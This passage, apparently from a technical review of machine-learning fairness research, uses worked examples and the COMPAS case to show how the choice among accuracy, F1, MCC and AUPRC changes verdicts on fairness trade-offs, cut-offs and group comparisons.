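The correction also affected the paper's comparisons with a simple benchmark for the trade-off between fairness and performance, because some of those comparisons use precision or recall. After the correction, methods beat the benchmark in 52.4% of cases on average, up from less than 50%, and the best method beat it in 81.2%, up from 71.3%.

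### Results from later studies

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 use several performance metrics, but none directly tests whether mitigation affects accuracy differently from both F1 and MCC.

Xiao and colleagues propose correlation tuning, a pre-processing method that edits the protected attribute in some training records. It measures the correlation between the attribute and the label with the phi coefficient, which has the same formula as MCC. It then changes the attribute from privileged to unprivileged in some records with the favourable label until the coefficient is zero.

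For example, when the numbers in Kamiran and Calders' job applicant data are multiplied by ten, 40 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women got the job, which gives a phi coefficient of 0.41 between sex and getting the job. Relabelling 25 of the successful men as women leaves 15 successes among 25 "men" and 45 among 75 "women". Both groups now have a success rate of 60%, so phi is zero. A second version of the method searches for the proportion of records to relabel that gives the best total score on accuracy, F1, SPD, AOD and EOD.

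The researchers tested both versions on ten tasks with six types of model, repeating each experiment 20 times. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute and a logistic regression as the model, the second version had these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, women | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| EOD (absolute) | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| SPD (absolute) | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The model identified twice as large a share of high-income women, while its accuracy fell by only 0.01. Xiao and colleagues take such results as evidence that the method helps the unprivileged group without substantially harming overall performance. They also measured F1 and MCC, but for mitigated models they report them only as part of a pooled result. Across 15 pairs of performance and fairness metrics, the second version beat the trade-off benchmark in 79.9% of cases.

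The table allows a rough estimate of F1. The original EOD implies a TPR of about 0.45 for men. After mitigation, the men's rate must be between 0.34 and 0.38, since it is within 0.02 of the women's. Women are only about 15% of the high earners in Adult, so the loss for men outweighs the gain for women, and overall TPR falls from about 0.41 to between 0.34 and 0.38. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies that F1 for the favourable class fell from about 0.52 to between 0.46 and 0.49, a relative loss of roughly 6% to 11%, compared with about 1% for accuracy. The estimate matches the pattern for prejudice remover, but it covers one task and one model. Extending it to other datasets would be risky, partly because the Default and Compas results appear to be swapped in the paper's table for two of the six models.

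In *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board*, a 2025 preprint, Parziale, Voria and colleagues report 5,940 experiments on ordinary engineering practices that might also improve fairness, such as balancing the classes, rescaling features and selecting the most informative ones. For classification, they measured accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but not MCC. They then divided each loss of performance by the accompanying change in a fairness metric and averaged the results into one cost-effectiveness ratio for each practice and task.

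That average hides differences between metrics. In the 2023 study, for example, Fair-SMOTE with one attribute changed accuracy by −0.044, macro-precision by −0.061, macro-recall by +0.051 and macro-F1 by +0.011. These changes average only −0.011, although recall rose substantially while precision and accuracy fell.

The ratio also becomes very large when fairness hardly changes. With any metric, a performance loss of 0.01 and a fairness change of 0.0001 give a ratio with an absolute value of 100. This probably explains why undersampling the larger class on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, has a ratio of −0.2 for logistic regression and −45.8 for XGBoost, a tree-based model. Parziale and colleagues advise readers to look at the separate changes in fairness and performance alongside the ratio.

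*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) tests the most configurations of the three studies. It applies 12 mitigation methods and six types of model to seven healthcare datasets, which give 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Combining these with 11 fairness metrics, each calculated in two ways, and four performance metrics gives 69,696 configurations. The performance metrics are again accuracy, precision, recall and F1, so the results cannot show whether MCC follows the same pattern. Criscuolo and colleagues conclude that mitigation often lowers performance, but some methods improve fairness with little loss of predictive accuracy.

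Several of their datasets are useful for comparing accuracy with F1 because the positive class is much rarer than in Adult. For example, only about 5% of the people in the stroke data had a stroke. The positive class in these datasets is the illness or death that a doctor wants to predict, whereas in the two studies by Chen and colleagues it is the favourable label. But F1 can be very unstable on datasets with so few positives. The sepsis dataset has 878 patients, of whom about 35 died. The study divides small datasets into five test sets, which leaves about seven deaths in each, so a different prediction for one of those patients changes recall by about 14 percentage points.

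## How the choice of metric changes the verdict on a fairness trade-off

A mitigation method that makes a classifier fairer but less accurate may still be worth using. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests this by comparing the method with randomly overwriting some of the original classifier's predictions, a crude baseline that any useful method should beat. The comparison requires a performance metric, and the same set of decisions can beat this baseline on one metric but not on another.

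### How Fairea sorts methods

Fairea picks 10% of the original predictions at random, replaces them with the majority class, and recalculates fairness and performance. It does the same for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when everyone gets the same prediction and the groups' rates no longer differ. The trade-off baseline is the line that joins these results on a plot of bias against performance. Because the replacements are random, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained each original model 50 times, repeated the replacements 50 times at each percentage, and averaged the results.

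A mitigated classifier is another point on the same graph, in one of five regions:

| Region | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Falls | Rises |
| Good trade-off | Falls | Falls, but stays above the baseline |
| Poor trade-off | Falls | Falls below the baseline |
| Inverted trade-off | Rises | Rises |
| Lose-lose | Rises | Falls |

When a method achieves a good trade-off, Fairea also measures how good it is. It draws a vertical and a horizontal line from the method's point to the baseline and calculates the area enclosed by the two lines and the baseline.

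Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods this way, using accuracy as the only performance metric. They found that 34% of cases were lose-lose and another 15% were poor trade-offs.

### The baseline falls faster for F1 and MCC than for accuracy

Take the original classifier from the example of 1,000 people, with 144 true positives, 61 false positives, 96 false negatives and 699 true negatives. The majority class is the unfavourable one, so replacing a share m of the predictions turns that share of the approvals into refusals and leaves the existing refusals alone. On average, this has the following effects:

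- Every group's selection rate, TPR and FPR shrinks by the factor (1 − m), and so do SPD, EOD and AOD.
- Accuracy = 0.843 − 0.083m, where 0.083 is the classifier's lead over refusing everyone (0.760).
- F1 = 288(1 − m) / [205(1 − m) + 240]
- MCC = 0.550 · √[(1 − m)(1 − q) / (1 − (1 − m)q)], where q is the original selection rate, 0.205.

| Predictions replaced | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
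| Remaining SPD, EOD and AOD | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 0.843 | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.777 | 0.760 |
| F1, favourable class | 0.647 | 0.570 | 0.420 | 0.205 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.550 | 0.480 | 0.366 | 0.224 | 0 |

Replacing half the predictions halves the bias but loses 5% of the accuracy, 35% of the F1-score and 33% of the MCC. A method that halves the bias can therefore lose a third of its score and still match this baseline if the metric is MCC, but only a twentieth if it is accuracy.

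Now suppose a mitigation method halves SPD by approving more people, with 200 true positives, 165 false positives, 40 false negatives and 595 true negatives. The verdict depends on the metric:

| Metric | Original | Baseline at half the SPD | Mitigated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.843 | 0.802 | 0.795 | Poor |
| Macro-precision | 0.791 | 0.758 | 0.742 | Poor |
| Macro-F1 | 0.773 | 0.650 | 0.757 | Good |
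| MCC | 0.550 | 0.366 | 0.547 | Good |
| Macro-recall | 0.760 | 0.630 | 0.808 | Win-win |

Macro-precision is strict because refusing approved people at random leaves the precision of the remaining approvals at about 0.70.

Some of these verdicts are close, which the labels don't show. On accuracy, the method falls short of the baseline by six or seven errors per thousand people. If it had reduced SPD by 60% instead of 50%, its trade-off would have been good on accuracy too.

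The "poor" verdict also implies an odd preference for the random replacements over the mitigated classifier. The random replacements leave about 102 people approved, of whom 72 are qualified, while the mitigated classifier approves 365, of whom 200 are qualified. Applicants would much prefer the mitigated classifier. A lender that earns one unit on a good loan and loses one on a default would slightly prefer the random replacements, which would earn it 41.5 units instead of 35.

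The accuracy baseline is especially strict when one class is rare, because a method that halves the bias is allowed to lose only half of the classifier's accuracy advantage over always predicting the majority class. This allowance is less than 1.5 points for a classifier with 90% accuracy on Bank, compared with more than 6 points for one with 67% accuracy on Compas. Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on Bank, their most imbalanced dataset, and suggest that balanced data are easier to classify. The stricter baseline may be part of the explanation.

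The baseline also depends on which label replaces the predictions. Max Hort's explanatory package for Fairea contains results for replacing predictions with the unfavourable class, the favourable class or random labels. In the example, replacing half of the predictions with the favourable class would give a baseline accuracy of only 0.54, which almost any method would beat.

Beating the baseline is a modest achievement, even when the baseline uses the majority class. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) describes it as a baseline for the "worst possible" trade-off. The paper cites a more demanding comparison by Cruz and Hardt, who found that methods acting before or during training never achieved a better trade-off than setting a separate cut-off for each group on the best available classifiers.

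### Metrics that do not fit the scheme

Fairea works only if the random replacements reduce bias and performance together, and metrics for a single class do not always fall. On German, where most people have the favourable label, the replacements increase the number of people approved, so recall for the favourable class rises to 1 while bias falls to 0. On Adult, the same happens to recall for the unfavourable class, so neither case has a trade-off to serve as a baseline. F1 for the favourable class gave a usable baseline in the example, but on German it would barely fall, since approving everyone scores 0.82. Chen and colleagues therefore used only accuracy, MCC and the three macro-averages.

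Error rate difference, the gap between the groups' shares of wrong predictions, fails for another reason. A classifier that refuses everyone is wrong about exactly the people with the favourable label, so each group's error rate equals its base rate, which on Adult is 31% for men and 11% for women. The replacements therefore push the gap towards 20 percentage points instead of removing it. A method cannot be compared with a baseline that makes fairness worse, so the study excluded this metric too.

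### How verdicts varied across pairs of metrics

Combining the five remaining performance metrics with SPD, EOD and AOD gives 15 pairs. Mitigation achieved a win-win or good trade-off in 42% of cases when measured by AOD and accuracy, the lowest share of any pair, and in 59% when measured by SPD and macro-recall. Chen and colleagues report this gap as 12%, but it is 17 percentage points. They correctly reported a 17-point gap, between 39% and 56%, in the study's July 2022 preprint, which used fewer types of model.

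The lowest pair in the preprint was AOD with macro-precision, and the highest was EOD with AUC (also called AUROC). The preprint's AUC appears to be macro-recall, because each of the 17 methods has the same average rank on both metrics. The two are equal when researchers calculate AUC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Both versions of the study therefore fit the worked example, in which the trade-off looked worst under accuracy and macro-precision and best under macro-recall.

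The two pairs differ in both metrics, though, so some of the 17 points must come from the fairness metric. Its effect can be large for a method designed around one fairness metric. With accuracy as the performance metric, reject option classification tuned for SPD was lose-lose in 1.3% of cases when fairness was measured by SPD, but in 22.6% when it was measured by AOD.

Which method looks best also depends on how a study summarises the verdicts. Reweighing achieved a win-win or good trade-off in 77% of cases, more than any other method. But when the researchers ranked the methods by region, and by area within the good region, reweighing came first in only 13% of scenarios, compared with 30% for Fairway. Reweighing is thus a relatively safe choice for a lender that can try only one method, but testing several may well reveal a better one.

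### Choosing a model with one combined score

An organisation choosing between many models needs a single winner. Ma, Ermakova and Fabian (2024), in *FairGridSearch*, add performance and bias together:

cost = (1 − performance) + |bias|

They measured performance with MCC rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or (MCC + 1)/2. They trained 930 models on each of the Adult, Compas and German datasets, varying the type of model, its settings, the mitigation method and the cut-off. The winning model on Adult combined reweighing with reject option classification and had an MCC of 0.62 and a statistical parity difference (SPD) of 0.009.

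Ma and colleagues' results suggest that using another performance metric could change the winner, although they did not repeat the selection with one. MCC and balanced accuracy, which is the same as macro-recall, were the only pair of metrics strongly correlated on all three datasets. Mitigation significantly lowered performance in 22% to 65% of cases, depending on the metric.

The table shows the effect of such a change on Goethals and colleagues' results for Adult, using the cost formula with SPD as the measure of bias. The F1 and MCC values behind the last two columns were calculated from the published accuracies and selection rates.

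| Method | Cost with accuracy | Cost with F1 | Cost with rescaled MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.454 | 0.659 | 0.524 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.339 | 0.588 | 0.425 |
| Separate cut-offs for each sex | 0.212 | 0.515 | 0.318 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.276 | 0.636 | 0.402 |
| Learning fair representations (LFR) | 0.239 | 0.964 | 0.442 |
| Reject option classification | 0.327 | 0.485 | 0.348 |

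LFR ranks second by accuracy, although it approves only 0.5% of people. It ranks fifth by MCC and last by F1. Separate cut-offs rank first by accuracy and MCC, and reject option classification ranks first by F1.

Rescaling MCC also affects the result because it halves every difference in MCC and so doubles the influence of fairness. With unscaled MCC, the lead of separate cut-offs over reject option classification shrinks from 0.030 to 0.012.

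### A search guided by accuracy

d'Alosio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, avoid a combined score by giving the user several models to choose from. Their method searches for good settings of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and for the share of protected attribute values to flip in the training data. It starts with 50 random candidates, then recombines and alters the best ones over 25 generations. The search judges candidates by accuracy and SPD, and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both.

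On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, SPD fell from 0.191 with an ordinary random forest to 0.164 with FairRF. Accuracy rose from 0.841 to 0.856 and MCC from 0.559 to 0.587, but the published F1 fell from 0.838 to 0.786. d'Alosio and Moussa see such falls in F1 as an expected trade-off for fairness.

That fall almost certainly comes from comparing two versions of F1. Every ordinary classifier in the paper's results has a recall equal to its accuracy, which suggests that the averages are weighted by class size. The ordinary forest's accuracy and MCC imply a weighted F1 of 0.838, exactly the published figure, and a macro-F1 of about 0.78. FairRF's 0.786 is a macro-F1, so the two models are about equal on that version of the metric.

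A smaller loss does seem real. The published figures imply that FairRF selected about 18% of people, compared with 22% for the ordinary forest, and had a TPR of about 58% instead of 62%. d'Alosio and Moussa also notice that FairRF does less well on recall than on accuracy, precision and MCC, and suggest that this may be because accuracy guides the search.

MCC does not have several versions, so it allows a fairer comparison on the other datasets:

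| Task | Model | Accuracy | MCC | SPD (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | FairRF | 0.901 | 0.486 | 0.183 |
| Bank, age | Random forest | 0.902 | 0.507 | 0.196 |
| Bank, age | Support vector machine | 0.889 | 0.346 | 0.123 |
| Mep, race | FairRF | 0.858 | 0.415 | 0.066 |
| Mep, race | Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.451 | 0.113 |

Across all the tasks and ordinary classifiers, FairRF had a significantly better MCC in 56.2% of comparisons and a significantly worse one in 12.5%, so searching on accuracy did not generally sacrifice MCC. The support vector machine on Bank shows the risk of relying only on accuracy and SPD, the two metrics that guide the search. Compared with FairRF, its accuracy is only 0.012 lower and its SPD is much lower, but its MCC is also 29% lower.

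*A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024) uses F1 to search for models because one class is often much rarer than the other.

### Each metric favours a different cut-off

Most classifiers output a probability, and the cut-off determines how many people they approve. Suppose the probabilities are accurate and a lender is considering one more applicant, whose chance of repaying is s. Whether approval improves the expected score depends on the metric:

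- Accuracy rises if s is above 0.5.
- F1 rises if s is above half the current F1, as in the rule from Lipton and colleagues. Approval adds 2s to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to its denominator.
- MCC rises if s is above the midpoint between two shares: the share of approved people who would repay (a) and the share of refused people who would repay (b).

The rule for MCC holds for one applicant among many and follows from MCC's covariance formula. With base rate p and selection rate q, MCC is proportional to (TP − pq) / √[q(1 − q)], where TP is the share of the population who are true positives. Approving slightly more people raises TP by s per unit increase in q. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = p + (½ − q)(a − b). Since p = b + q(a − b), this simplifies to s = (a + b)/2.

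The best cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 achievable, so it is never above 0.5. The best cut-off for MCC can be higher. For example, it is 0.60 if 80% of approved applicants and 40% of refused ones would repay.

To see what this does to fairness, take 1,000 applicants with the following chances of repaying:

| Chance of repaying | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 10 |
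| 0.45 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.32 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 380 | 300 |

Each metric is highest at a different cut-off:

| | Cut-off 0.50 | Cut-off 0.40 | Cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.828** | 0.820 | 0.784 |
| MCC | 0.475 | **0.493** | 0.478 |
| F1, favourable class | 0.547 | 0.609 | **0.614** |
| Men selected | 18.3% | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| Women selected | 7.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| SPD (absolute) | 0.108 | 0.158 | 0.117 |
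| EOD (absolute) | 0.217 | 0.266 | 0.156 |

Choosing the cut-off by F1 instead of accuracy more than triples the selection rate for women, without any bias mitigation. SPD is lowest at the cut-off chosen by accuracy, while EOD is lowest at the one chosen by F1. This pattern depends on how many people in each group have scores near the cut-off.

The best cut-offs for F1 and MCC also depend on the other applicants' probabilities, so the same applicant might get a loan in one month and not in another. In Lipton and colleagues' example for F1, a case with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. If all the others in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best cut-off is about one third and the case counts as negative.

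Experiments confirm that changing the cut-off can reverse a fairness verdict. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, a 2026 paper on demographic fairness assessment, tested one model at a range of cut-offs. As the cut-off rose, the gap in false positive rates between groups approached 0, while the gap in false negative rates approached 1. At very high cut-offs, the model approves almost nobody in the worse-off group, so it wrongly approves hardly anyone and wrongly refuses nearly every qualified person in that group.

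Some cut-offs look fair only because the classifier gives almost everyone the same decision. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) retrained a mitigation method for each cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 and found near-constant classifiers with trivially low unfairness at the extremes. On the German dataset, accuracy was exactly 0.700 for cut-offs below 0.2, the same as approving everyone. Ma and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. On two of their three datasets, the cut-offs with the highest performance could make fairness vary widely between models, while those with more stable fairness tended to limit performance.

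Researchers can also mistake a change of cut-off for an effect of mitigation. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested a post-processing method that chooses cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy while meeting an equalized odds constraint. The other models in the comparison kept their default cut-offs. The method lowered accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup by 13.3 percentage points on average, but lowered the worst subgroup's balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points.

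## Why F1 and MCC differ between groups with equal error rates

F1 and MCC both depend on the base rate, so either can differ greatly between groups even when the classifier has the same error rates in each. Researchers who calculate either metric separately for each group and treat a difference as a sign of unfairness may therefore be measuring a difference in base rates.

### Two groups with identical error rates

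Suppose a lender assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 500 would repay, and in group B, 100 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| True positives | 400 | 80 |
| False negatives | 100 | 20 |
| False positives | 100 | 180 |
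| True negatives | 400 | 720 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| F1, favourable class | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| F1, unfavourable class | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| MCC | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, so EOD and AOD are both 0. Yet F1 is 0.36 lower in group B and MCC is 0.19 lower. Group B has far more defaulters, so the same FPR produces 180 wrongful approvals there, compared with 100 in group A. Only 80 of group B's approvals are correct.

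The difference between the groups reverses when F1 is computed for the unfavourable class, so a researcher who counted defaulters as the positive class would conclude that the model works better for group B.

Accuracy is equal here only because the model gets 80% of each class right. If the FPR were 0.10 in both groups, accuracy would be 0.85 in group A and 0.89 in group B.

Closing the F1 gap would require very unequal error rates. If TPR stays at 0.80, group B reaches an F1 of 0.80 only when its false positives fall from 180 to 20, which is an FPR of 2.2%. The lender could also close the gap by making the model worse for group A, but if FPR stayed the same, group A's TPR would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.34. Approving everyone in group A would give it an F1 of 0.67, which is still higher than group B's.

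The gap can also change while the model stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a group's TPR and FPR stay constant when its base rate changes but the people within each class keep the same mix of characteristics. A model that satisfies equalized odds therefore continues to do so, but selection rates and precision generally change. If group B's base rate rose from 10% to 20%, its F1 would rise from 0.44 to 0.62, halving the gap with group A.

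### Precision and both error rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the link between precision, error rates and base rate p in one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − precision) / precision] · TPR

The equation follows from equating two expressions for the ratio of false to true positives and solving for FPR. The first is (1 − p)·FPR / (p·TPR), because false positives make up (1 − p)·FPR of a group and true positives make up p·TPR. The second is (1 − precision) / precision. For group B, the equation gives (0.1/0.9) · (0.692/0.308) · 0.80 = 0.20, as in the table.

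If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR, only p / (1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side, so different base rates lead to different FPRs. The main exception is a classifier with no false positives, which has a precision of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group. F1 then equals 2·TPR / (1 + TPR), which does not depend on the base rate, but MCC still depends on it. With a TPR of 0.80 and no false positives, MCC would be 0.82 in group A and 0.88 in group B.

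Also requiring equal selection rates makes the problem worse. Garg and colleagues show that groups can have equal precision and equal selection rates only if their TPRs are inversely proportional to their base rates. The lender would then have to approve five times as large a share of good applicants in group B as in group A.

Chouldechova's equation explains a dispute about COMPAS, the commercial risk score recorded in the Compas dataset. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk label had about the same precision for both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova found that the score had roughly equal precision at every cut-off from 4 upwards on its ten-point scale but unequal error rates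 across the range of cut-offs.

Unless stated otherwise, the table uses ProPublica's cut-off, and rearrest is the positive class. The last four rows come from combining the published error rates with the number of defendants in each group.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| TPR | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.59 |
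| F1, rearrest | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| F1, no rearrest | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| MCC | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The F1-score for rearrest suggests that COMPAS works better for Black defendants, while the F1-score for no rearrest suggests the opposite. MCC is nearly equal for the two groups, although their FPRs differ by 21 percentage points. None of these three scores would have revealed the disparity in error rates that ProPublica found.

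That difference in FPR can directly affect the penalties defendants receive. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in FPR. If a high-risk label added ten months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts.

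### The case for comparing precision

Of the 260 people approved in group B, 180 (69%) would default, compared with 20% of those approved in group A. A default can damage a borrower's finances for years, so people who accept these loans have good reason to care about the lower precision that reduces group B's F1.

Precision can also affect how others treat the people selected. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that unequal precision in hiring gives an employer a reason to distinguish between hired men and women when later deciding on promotion and retention. It suggests that error rates may matter more to applicants deciding what to do. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends comparing precision when acting on a positive prediction has serious consequences, as in firing employees or assessing the risk of child maltreatment, and comparing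 TPRs when missed positives matter more.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. Long assumes that scores are calibrated, so a given score means the same probability in every group. In one example, the organisers of a caving trip want to exclude people over six feet tall but know only the length of each person's stride. A given stride indicates the same chance of being too tall for a man as for a woman. The organisers exclude everyone above a certain stride length, including 40 of the 80 men and 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go. The false positive rates are 50% for men and 20% for women, although the rule treats everyone with the same stride alike. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

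*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same conflict in a simulation. Two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a calibrated score separates the classes equally well in both. The error rates differ at every cut-off, although no prejudice was built into the score.

Long's argument implies that the lender's equal error rates are not neutral. Applicants approved in group B are, on average, much less likely to repay, so the lender is applying a more lenient standard to that group. This is a strong objection to treating equalized odds as the definition of fairness, but it is weaker when the labels are suspect. For example, COMPAS was tested against rearrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol, so even a score calibrated to rearrest may not be calibrated to reoffending.

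Requiring equal precision can also have strange effects. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the most profitable decision rules under that requirement and shows that the best rule for one group is sometimes to select its least promising members. The two-group example suggests how this can happen. Approving everyone in group A would give a precision of 0.50, still above group B's 0.31. To match group B's precision without changing its decisions there, a lender would have to refuse some of the best applicants in group A. Alternatively, it could approve fewer people in group B.

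The appropriate comparison therefore depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests comparing false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second examination, false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single cut-off. Each of these measures is simpler than F1. Someone concerned about the precision of loan approvals learns more from the groups' precision values of 0.80 and 0.31 than from their F1-scores of 0.80 and 0.44, which also include recall.

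### F1 gaps as a fairness metric

Researchers nevertheless use F1 gaps to measure fairness. López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, studied a small model that detects the phrase "OK Aura", which activates a Spanish voice assistant. They calculated F1 for groups defined by sex, age and accent, and defined predictive disparity as the largest difference in F1 between any two groups.

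They then tried to reduce that disparity without giving the model any demographic information. The most consistent method was frequency masking, which deletes a random band of frequencies from some training recordings so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any one band. They report that it reduced predictive disparity by 39.94% for sex, 83.65% for age and 40.48% for accent.

These percentages describe very small changes. Before mitigation, F1 was 0.9863 for men and 0.9825 for women. Afterwards, it was 0.9828 for men and 0.9851 for women. The gap shrank from 0.0038 to 0.0023 and reversed to favor women, partly because the model got worse for men.

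Assuming no false alarms, the scores fit the following numbers of missed recordings:

| Comparison | Group with higher F1 before | Group with lower F1 before |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men: 8, then 10, of 296 | Women: 7, then 6, of 204 |
| Age | 21–30: 1, then 3, of 115 | 41–50: 9, then 8, of 265 |
| Accent | Central southern: 7, then 9, of 278 | Northern: 3, then 3, of 70 |

These counts reproduce all three published percentages. The percentage for age matches only if the youngest group's F1 is 0.9868 instead of the printed 0.9880, which is probably a typing error. In every comparison, the higher-scoring group lost two recordings and the lower-scoring group gained at most one. For accent, the entire reduction came from worse results for central southern speakers.

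The counts also suggest that the percentages for age and accent compare only the two groups that started furthest apart. The study's own definition uses the largest gap between any two groups, and by that definition the published scores imply a reduction of about 60% for age and only 3% for accent.

Chance could easily account for the sex gap. If the true rate of missed recordings were 3% for both sexes, samples of this size would produce an average F1 gap of about 0.006, larger than the gap before mitigation. The real uncertainty is greater because the test recordings come from only 47 people. López and colleagues describe the results as indicative trends, given the small number of speakers.

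They also warn that F1 does not distinguish between missed activations, where the user has to repeat the phrase, and false activations, where the device responds when nobody has called it.

An F1 gap can thus be a sign of a difference that deserves investigation. Researchers cannot tell from the gap alone whether TPR, FPR or the base rate caused it, and a smaller gap does not show that anyone has benefited. If this test really produced no false alarms, the base rate did not affect F1, and the gaps reflect only differences in recall.

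Some researchers use equity-scaled metrics, which account for both overall quality and gaps between groups, to try to avoid rewarding models that are equally bad for everyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026) uses them to test AI systems that write medical reports, noting that several general-purpose models have small gaps but much lower overall quality. *FairEnc* (2026) defines an equity-scaled F1 for detecting the eye disease glaucoma. Such a score can penalise a method that closes the gap by harming the better-off group, but it is still calculated from each group's F1, so differences in base rates still affect it.

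### Does the area under the precision-recall curve favour one group?

Base rates can also influence which model researchers choose. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, examine this for the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve shows precision at every level of recall. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC when positives are rare.

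The same improvement to a ranking can change AUROC and AUPRC by different amounts. Suppose a model ranks six applicants from best to worst, and their true outcomes, in order, are default, repay, repay, default, default, repay. The model ranks a defaulter directly above someone who would repay twice, once at the top and once at the bottom. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 4/9 to 5/9. Average precision, a common approximation of AUPRC, is the mean of the precision at each person who would repay. Swapping the top pair raises it from 0.56 to 0.72, but swapping the bottom pair raises it only to 0.59.

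McDermott and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Correcting any neighbouring pair in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the pair's scores are higher. If a model's scores are accurate, people from a group with a very low base rate mostly have low scores, so most of the mistakes near the top, where corrections raise AUPRC more, involve the other group.

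Their theorem about groups assumes that the scores are perfectly calibrated for the lower-prevalence group, then lets that group's base rate approach zero. The probability that the correction that most improves AUPRC involves only members of the higher-prevalence group then approaches 1. The theorem describes this extreme case and does not specify how large the effect is at ordinary base rates.

The researchers therefore simulated two groups with base rates of 0.05 and 0.01 and an initial AUROC of about 0.85. In one test, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake most improved the chosen metric. In a more realistic test, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways, kept the version that scored best on that metric, and repeated this 25 times. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups together. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group in both tests, and in the shuffling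 test it made AUROC worse for the other group. However, the shuffling test had only 100 people per group, so a base rate of 0.01 means about one positive case, and that group's AUROC depended almost entirely on that one person's rank.

The results on real data were mixed. The researchers trained tree-based models on Adult, Compas, a law-school dataset and a hospital dataset, using sex and race as the protected attributes. They varied the weight given to each group to produce models that favoured different groups. They measured whether a higher overall AUPRC was associated with a larger AUROC advantage for the higher-prevalence group, and whether this association was stronger than the one for overall AUROC.

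Where base rates differed more, AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than AUROC did. Where base rates were similar, the results showed no consistent pattern. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in base rates. This supports the theory, but the correlation is based on only eight points, and the base-rate ratios were all well below the simulation's ratio of five.

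The theorem does not apply directly to F1 because it concerns changes in a ranking, and swapping two people on the same side of the cut-off leaves F1 unchanged. A swap that changes their decisions has the same effect on pooled F1 whichever group they belong to. McDermott and colleagues leave metrics with a single cut-off to future research.

F1 depends on precision, as AUPRC does, but the group in which an improvement raises F1 more depends on which rate improves. In the two-group example, pooled F1 is 0.706. The table shows how much it rises if a new model improves one rate by ten percentage points in one group.

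| Improvement | In group A | In group B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR rises from 0.80 to 0.90 | +0.046 | +0.009 |
| FPR falls from 0.20 to 0.10 | +0.027 | +0.050 |

Raising the TPR improves pooled F1 more in group A than in group B because group A has 50 positives and group B has only 10. Lowering the FPR improves it more in group B, which has 90 negatives to group A's 50. The same is true of pooled accuracy. Researchers who select models by pooled F1 may therefore neglect missed positives in a low-prevalence group, but F1 does not share AUPRC's general tendency to favour the higher-prevalence group.

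### Even the best possible model can perform unequally

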